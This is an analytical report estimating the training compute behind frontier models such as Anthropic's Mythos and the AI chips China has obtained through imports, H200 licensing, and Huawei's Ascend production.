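While the largest training runs have been growing, the compute needed to match an older model has been falling. Epoch AI estimates this algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, with an interval of twofold to sixfold. If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a developer using next year's best methods could expect to match it with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

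As a rough check, DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and did better on standard tests with 6.4 times less compute. That is a fall in compute of a little under threefold a year. This probably understates the progress, since V3 was the better model, but DeepSeek is an unusually efficient developer and the figure for GPT-4's compute is a leaked estimate.

Epoch AI took the threefold rate from its earlier research, so the rate may miss much of what reasoning models have added since 2024. Epoch estimates that new post-training techniques cut the pre-training needed to about a tenth. If that holds, the fall was much faster than threefold a year. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, guesses that new pre-training methods gave developers about three times as much effective compute in 2026 (comment on backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). He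 bases this on loss curves, not on direct measurement. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms, and most of the rest to more compute and data.

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer whose largest possible run has a tenth of the compute used for a frontier model could match that model in about two years through better algorithms alone. At sixfold a year it would take 15 months, and at twofold more than three years. Meanwhile, the leaders' models also improve, because they get the better algorithms as well as larger runs.

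The calculation also assumes that the lagging developer learns the new methods. Some of these spread through papers and openly published models, and distillation can replace part of the work. But the leading companies keep their best techniques secret, so a Chinese developer has to use some of its compute to rediscover them.

### What is known about Mythos

The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the main official document on Mythos, gives no figure for compute, parameters or tokens, and doesn't name the hardware. It describes the data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and adds that "substantial post-training" followed the pre-training.

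A later passage gives indirect evidence about the size of Mythos's training run. Anthropic plotted its models on its capability index and found that progress had sped up with Mythos, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where it split the trend. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details as "research-sensitive". If better methods produced most of the improvement, Mythos might not have needed an enormous run. But Anthropic was examining whether AI tools had begun to speed up its own research, and the human research could well have included learning how to make a much larger run work.

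Outsiders' initial estimates were high. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic had used around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on its total compute supply. A forum estimate put the figure at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming that a leading developer could use the equivalent of 200,000 H100s on one run for three months, at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same run would have used only about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

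Both guesses are based on what Anthropic could afford, not on information about Mythos itself. They fit the growth trend. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would have reached 1.7 × 10²⁷ by the time of Mythos in April 2026. But in 2025 You told Transformer that no pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ until 2027, and Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest run it knows of.

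Anthropic gave the first hard information in early December 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, relays a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He wrote that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that this included reinforcement learning.

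This was lower than Anthropic had led people to expect. In March 2025, it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). In May 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was that about 30 notable models worldwide would exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. If most of Anthropic's models are below 10²⁶, the true number may be near the lower end of that range.

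The statement may not apply to Mythos, though. Nesov points out that McCandlish wrote "most", so Mythos and Fable, the line that includes Anthropic's strongest generally available model, could have used more. Mythos Preview also went only to selected partners, so it's unclear whether Anthropic would count it as a released model.

Nesov still revised downwards because of the statement, and now considers about a quarter of the original 3 × 10²⁶ guess for the Claude Opus 4 models plausible. Cutting the 1.3 × 10²⁷ guess for Mythos to a quarter would give about 3 × 10²⁶, which Nesov also assumes, for the sake of argument, for the first version of Fable. But there is no particular reason to apply the same correction to Mythos.

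### Was it a mundane amount?

Lee calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, or at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025).

| If Mythos took | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with Doubao-pro | Time on the largest data centre of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | one fifth | 4 times | about a week |
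| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | three fifths | 12 times | about three weeks |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.6 times | 52 times | about three months |

Huang's description, "fairly mundane", is reasonable if either of the lower figures is right. In that case, Mythos needed less compute than xAI had used for a model nine months earlier, and an American developer with a large data centre could have trained it in weeks. If the highest figure is right, the description is wrong, because Mythos was the largest run on record.

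Anthropic's statement makes the highest figure less likely, because it shows that the assumptions behind such guesses were too high for most of its other models, but it doesn't rule that figure out. The public record therefore slightly supports his claim about Mythos.

A training run that is ordinary in the United States could be unusually large for China. Even 10²⁶ FLOP is about four times the compute used to train Doubao-pro, though Chinese developers have probably trained larger models since Epoch AI's list ended in mid-2025.

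## How much compute does a developer need besides the final training run?

The estimates for Mythos, from 10²⁶ FLOP upwards, cover only its final training run. Before the final run, a developer trains many small models to compare designs, then some larger ones to check that the best design still works at scale. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a developer wants to be sure it has the algorithms right before it commits to a long, expensive run. Some of these preliminary runs fail, and others produce finished models that the developer never releases. Developers also use older models to generate training text for the new one. After releasing a model, the developer needs more chips to run it for users.

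Definitions of the final training run differ. Denain and Wu include post-training, so they count a released model's reinforcement learning as part of its final run, but not the experiments used to work out how to do it. They exclude synthetic data generation, which the European Commission includes.

### Research compute against final runs

Companies rarely reveal how they divide their compute. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, which they calculated by converting each model's FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars. Because companies spend the money months before a model comes out, they matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they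 compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in calendar 2025.

The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and booked $1 billion for research compute, a cost that it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Most of the final-run cost was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. (At 16-bit speed and the usual utilisation, the same chips would have done roughly 2 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, several times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI inferred from GPT-4.5's test scores.)

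| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For every dollar that went to final runs, then, these companies spent between about four and ten dollars on R&D compute in total.

MiniMax's share is the least certain. A large part of its final-run cost is one video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%, and this is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo. A separate Epoch AI breakdown gives almost the same R&D total, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025. If that period is right, MiniMax spent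 more over the full year and its share is lower than 22.6%. Z.ai's share may be too high as well, because its disclosed spending covers rented compute and leaves out the hardware it owns.

All these shares are of spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, since chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers fix errors. The final runs therefore probably accounted for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

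The size of the final run is also a poor guide to how total spending changes. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave for V3 covers only chip rental for the final training run. DeepSeek's technical report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, which can be much larger than that sum. Z.ai, for example, spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025.

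DeepSeek has not published its research spending. If V3 was its only large run that year, and took the same share of the year's R&D compute as final runs did at the other three companies, DeepSeek would have spent between $25 million and $58 million on R&D compute. Nobody outside the company knows whether it divided its compute that way.

### The fleets of the leading American developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that each of five American developers uses for R&D and serving customers. The estimates include rented chips and exclude chips that a parent company uses for something else. The 2024 figures come from the accompanying documentation.

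| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0× |

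OpenAI's figure is among the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted those figures into chip counts using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI, and it calls its assumption about Google in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess".

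The five medians add up to about 6 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were running worldwide at the time, so the five developers had about 40 to 50% of them. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and probably more by April, when Huang compared what it "has" with Huawei's "millions" of chips. Epoch AI has not yet added Chinese developers to its data, and no similar series exists for them.

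Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company spent $7.3 billion in all of 2025, less than in that one quarter of 2026.

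Spending on compute may have grown faster than the number of chips. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, which it said were much more expensive than multi-year contracts. Long-term contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, but Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e from October 2026, or roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. At prices in that range, $9.9 billion would rent 1 million to 3.5 million H100e for a quarter.

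Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that serving paying customers took at most 27%. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025. But Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, so the share spent on serving them might be higher if it had more chips.

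### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the low figure for Mythos, in 90 days. An H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit peak does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes 70 million chip-hours, or 32,500 H100s for 90 days.

If every chip-hour costs the same, the shares that Denain and Wu calculated apply to chip-hours as well as to dollars. The table assumes that this is the developer's only final run of the year and uses the highest and lowest of the three shares.

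| What the developer does | Chip-hours in a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 70 million | 32,500, for 90 days |
| Final run and research | 310–730 million | 35,500–83,500, all year |
| The same, with 27% of all compute for serving | 430 million–1.0 billion | 49,000–114,000, all year |
| The same, with 50% of all compute for serving | 620 million–1.5 billion | 71,000–167,000, all year |

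Research multiplies the chip-hours a developer needs by four to ten, but it increases the number of chips needed by much less, because experiments can use the chips during the nine months of the year when the final run isn't using them. If the multiple is only four, though, the final run would occupy more than 90% of the research fleet for three months, and Josh You thought even half the fleet was too much for OpenAI. Serving customers adds to the number of chips more directly, because they expect answers during the final run too.

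A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would triple every figure in the example. The largest fleet would then be about 500,000 H100s, still less than half of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic releases several models a year and was also building up capacity for later ones.

The same arithmetic gives a weak check on the guesses for Mythos. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, which would buy about 2 billion chip-hours at $2 an hour. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about a tenth of that, similar to OpenAI's share in 2024. The guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which assumed 200,000 H100e for three months, would have taken about a fifth. That is possible, but unusually large for a frontier developer's single run.

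### What a follower can skip

A developer behind the frontier can learn from papers, distillation, rumours and the behaviour of leading models. Just knowing that a method works saves the developer from testing the alternatives. In the example, a developer that needed no experiments could make do with 32,500 H100s for 90 days, about a tenth of the chip-hours that a developer with OpenAI's 2024 ratio would use.

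There is little evidence that followers save this much. If they did, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute than of OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is higher, which fits Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax trained on Claude's answers, but most of the difference disappears when Hailuo, its video model, is excluded. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

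The share of R&D compute that goes to final runs may be a poor test of how much copying saves. A follower with a good recipe can shrink its final runs as well as skip experiments, so the share might hardly change. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did on R&D compute, but part of that gap comes from their models being less capable, so it doesn't measure what copying saves either.

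Each company spent at least three-quarters of its R&D compute on something other than final runs, so neither came close to doing without experiments. Grok 4 is some evidence that a large run can't make up for lacking the leaders' secret methods. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

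A follower needs as much compute to serve each answer as the original developer does, if their models have the same design. MiniMax spent $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent only $9 million in the first half. But both publish most of their models, so other companies can run them on their own chips. The two developers' spending leaves out that compute, but China as a whole still needs it.

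Serving also pays for the next round of research. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from customers who cost $2.4 billion to serve. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, quotes the company's disclosure that model versions released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. A developer that matches a frontier model a year late would therefore have the capability but struggle to earn as much from it, and it would have to keep paying for new runs just to stay a year behind.

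## How many AI chips has China bought legally or made itself?

A developer that trains a 10²⁶ FLOP model, does the research behind it and serves customers needs roughly 50,000 to 170,000 H100s all year. China gets its chips through legal imports, its own production, smuggling and rented foreign data centres. Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated legal imports at about 460,000 H100e and Chinese-designed chips at about 904,000 H100e. The total of about 1.36 million is only a little more than the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic alone was probably using at the end of 2025.

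### What Nvidia could sell, and when

Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the same Nvidia chips as anyone else, the best of which was the A100, released in 2020. That month, the United States limited both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with two chips that had slower links, the H800 and the A800, which was a variant of the A100. The United States restricted both in October 2023 and set a much stricter limit on speed, so Nvidia designed the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. The H20 still has high memory bandwidth, which makes it better for inference than for training.

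The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to license it again, but few sales followed. According to TrendForce, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H20 brought in only $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 because large orders never arrived. Even at $10,000 a chip, that is 5,000 chips.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession, since the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the January 2026 rule limited shipments to China to half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. Outside laboratories had to test the chips in the United States, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. The US government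 approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

### Did the H200s arrive?

Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia aimed to start shipping H200s before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February 2026, with initial orders of about 40,000 to 80,000 chips. Beijing had not yet approved any purchases. In the spring, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that Nvidia had shipped none. Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said at the time that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

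In November 2026, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported, citing unnamed sources, that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months, and that intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes. If "several" means between three companies and all ten approved buyers, 30,000 to 100,000 H200s arrived with Beijing's consent. That fits an earlier report, cited by CNA, that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and only for training.

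About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Each counts as one H100e, so this stockpile is larger than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a modest number of deliveries. In August, NVIDIA (2026) told investors that its forecast for the quarter to October assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, so that forecast is poor evidence that nothing was shipped. Nvidia did not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from H200s. Based on the prices in CNA's report, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 H200s.

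The $2.4 billion can't be payment for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because that would be only $4,000 each. Nvidia may have recorded those sales in another quarter or under another country, or may not have recorded them yet.

CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that on 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, but Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* notes that the US had tightened its chip rules the day before. China may still receive weaker chips in large numbers, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the American rules. The cards' list prices total over $35 billion, according to CNA, which doesn't say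 how many Nvidia has delivered.

### Counting legal imports

ChinaTalk takes its chip numbers from Epoch AI's sales data and checks them against the sellers' financial reports. As with the H200 above, the basic calculation is revenue from China divided by a price per chip. It works best for the chips that Nvidia designed for China, because nearly all of them went there. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so outsiders have to guess China's share.

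| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | Same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
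| **Total** | | **about 1,970,000** | **about 460,000** |

China has legally bought about two million American AI chips, but together they provide less than a quarter of the compute that two million H800s would. The H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, makes up 6% of the chips and a quarter of the compute. The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the compute.

ChinaTalk's 90% range is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, and it attributes most of the width to the A100. The A100 can't explain the whole range, because the low end is 68,000 below the central figure and A100s contribute only 62,000 to that figure. ChinaTalk also describes the MI308X as AMD's equivalent of the H20 but counts each one as 0.66 H100e, compared with 0.15 for the H20. At the H20's rate, the total would fall by about 17,000, which is less than 4%.

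The total includes every chip ever sold, even those that have since worn out. It leaves out the H200 because ChinaTalk could not confirm any deliveries when it did the count. Adding 30,000 to 100,000 H200s would bring legal imports to roughly 490,000 to 560,000 H100e by November 2026, not counting RTX cards.

### Chips from Chinese designers

| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
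| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Five smaller designers | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |
| **Total** | **about 2,445,000** | **about 904,000** | |

Huawei accounts for about half of the chips in ChinaTalk's count and more than three-quarters of the compute. Baidu has sold more chips than Cambricon or Hygon but ranks below both by compute.

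The 90% range, 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, is wider than the one for imports. ChinaTalk attributes this to uncertainty about the number of chips and about how to convert them to H100e, especially Huawei's. The 910C has no native support for the 8-bit decimal format that defines the H100e, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' 16-bit speeds instead, which doesn't show how well they perform in practice.

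The count probably misses some recent output. The figures for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame, three of the smaller designers, only go up to about mid-2025. ChinaTalk also left out a few companies that have each shipped at least 10,000 chips because it couldn't find the chips' specifications. Several designers plan to list on a stock exchange, and their prospectuses may give better numbers.

### Working out Huawei's output from its parts

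Huawei does not publish a count of the Ascends it ships, so analysts estimate how many it could have assembled from the parts it had. An Ascend contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of HBM. The 910B has one die and 64 GB of memory, or four stacks of 16 GB. The 910C has two dies and eight stacks. Some chips also fail when the parts are put together, so:

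finished chips ≈ the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × share of packages that work

Many of the dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced chips. American rules bar TSMC from supplying Huawei, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei got around them in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers, the silicon discs from which dies are cut, through a shell company called Sophgo. The fullest public estimate of the number of dies comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, which Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It puts the total at more than 2.9 million.

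The 1.25 million Ascends in ChinaTalk's count contain 1.9 million dies. If a fifth of packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed 2.4 million dies to make them. The TSMC dies alone would have been enough, so Huawei may have needed few Chinese-made dies for its first 1.25 million chips. Patel and colleagues include SMIC dies in their shipment figures, so Huawei did use some, but they also think its output would have been much lower without the TSMC stock.

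SMIC's problem is yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Defects are spread over the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. It calculates that only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate. The same formula gives about 18% for the 910C's 665 mm² dies and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the newer dies smaller to improve yield.

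SMIC could make many 910Cs even at low yields. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, which makes 43 million a year. If 18% worked, that would be 7.7 million, enough for well over 3 million 910Cs at two dies each if SMIC made nothing else. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but a fifth of its capacity would still supply more than 600,000 910Cs a year. However, JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC.

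### Why memory is the bottleneck

Huawei's HBM came mostly from Samsung. The US announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates and 11.4 million in total, and that other sources brought China's total to 13 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

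Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, on top of the TSMC dies. But they estimated that Huawei would finish only 805,000 Ascend chips because it lacked the memory for more.

Epoch AI estimated how much of the stockpile remained at the end of 2025, assuming that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. The chips Huawei produced from late 2024 to the end of 2025, about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, contain 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million including those lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would make about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 to allow for memory smuggled in 2025, a figure it calls highly speculative.

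In the April interview, Huang said China had plenty of HBM2. Most of the Samsung stockpile was HBM2E, an improved version of that generation, so he was partly right at the time. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026, and after that Huawei will depend on HBM that Chinese companies can make or smugglers can bring in. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

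### Conflicting figures for Huawei

| Source | Period | Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000, mostly 910Bs |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Jeffrey Kessler, US Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Early 2024 to early 2026 | 1,250,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, forecast | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 from Chinese HBM |
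| Epoch AI, median estimate | 2026 | 1,500,000 |

Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues call the number "significantly off the mark". Kessler may have counted only chips made with Chinese dies, leaving out Huawei's stock of TSMC dies. But Patel and colleagues thought SMIC alone could supply far more than 200,000.

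Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. That comes to about $9,300 per chip if it sold 805,000 chips, or $37,500 if it sold 200,000, which is nearly the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's much faster B300. Some of the revenue may come from networking and complete systems, which would lower both prices, but the higher count is still much easier to believe.

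The three larger estimates share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI's study uses the same figure of 13 million HBM stacks and SemiAnalysis's estimates of memory production. If SemiAnalysis's memory estimates are wrong, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed over 1,000 super-nodes, large linked systems built from 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). This statement is a partial check on these estimates. If each super-node has the standard 384 chips, together they contain about 384,000, or about 60% of the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count. Kessler's figure for 2025 is hard to reconcile with that many chips in one type of system, unless Huawei built most of the chips in 2026.

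### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, based on existing orders. It aimed to make about 750,000 of the 950PR, one of two versions of the new Ascend 950. The Wall Street Journal reported a target of 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds. Epoch AI arrives at the same total by adding up the memory available for each chip.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Approximate H100e | Memory |
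|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Slower, non-HBM type, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |
| **Total** | **1,500,000** | **880,000** | |

This is five times as many Ascends as Patel and colleagues had predicted, but their forecast covered only chips with Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI's figure for those is almost the same. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which Huawei built around cheaper memory with less than half the bandwidth of the 950DT's. The 950PR is meant for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's text. This stage depends less on fast memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed memory like the 950PR's as unsuitable for large-scale inference. If Epoch AI's breakdown is right, more than half of Huawei's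 compute in 2026 came from chips that needed no foreign memory.

There is no full count yet of Huawei's 2026 shipments, but several reports suggest that demand exceeded supply. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged in September that it couldn't make enough chips to meet domestic demand. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed component shortages. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year.

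### Forecasts of Chinese supply

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be a little under 4% of that, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the error ranges.

The study also estimates that the gap would be much larger if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much HBM, after allowing for defective memory, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the gap in compute is nearly 200 times. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, because CXMT is on course to raise the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips would do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the gap in compute would still be about 100 times.

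Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM. That is about eight times what Chinese HBM supported in 2026, but only slightly more than Huawei's total for 2026, which also included chips made with the stockpile and the 950PR. The forecast is probably too low for Huawei's total output in 2028, because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. Huawei's September roadmap includes one such chip, the 960PR, which has a quarter of the memory bandwidth of the 960DT.

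Huawei also brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. This may not help much while memory is scarce. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT in 8-bit arithmetic, but it has 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. Each gigabyte would therefore support less compute than in that version.

Early in 2026, Erich Grunewald, a researcher who follows the chip trade, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of this to come from legally imported H200s, about 25% from Huawei's domestically made Ascends, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, his median is 800,000 H100e, with about 480,000 from H200s, 200,000 from domestically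 made Ascends and 120,000 from the other sources.

He was roughly right about how many H200s Nvidia would supply, since 600,000 reached Hong Kong, but Beijing seems to have let in only 30,000 to 100,000 by November, at most a fifth of his figure. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is more than four times his. Together, the Ascends and H200s come to about 0.9 to 1 million H100e, above his median but well inside his range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. His total may have held up because the two large errors partly cancelled out.

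### Has Huawei shipped "millions" of chips?

Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascends in 2025, so if Huang meant its record year, "millions" is too high. Its total over all years was about 1.3 million by the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2026, the total would have reached about 1.7 million by April 2026, which is closer to "millions" but still short of two million.

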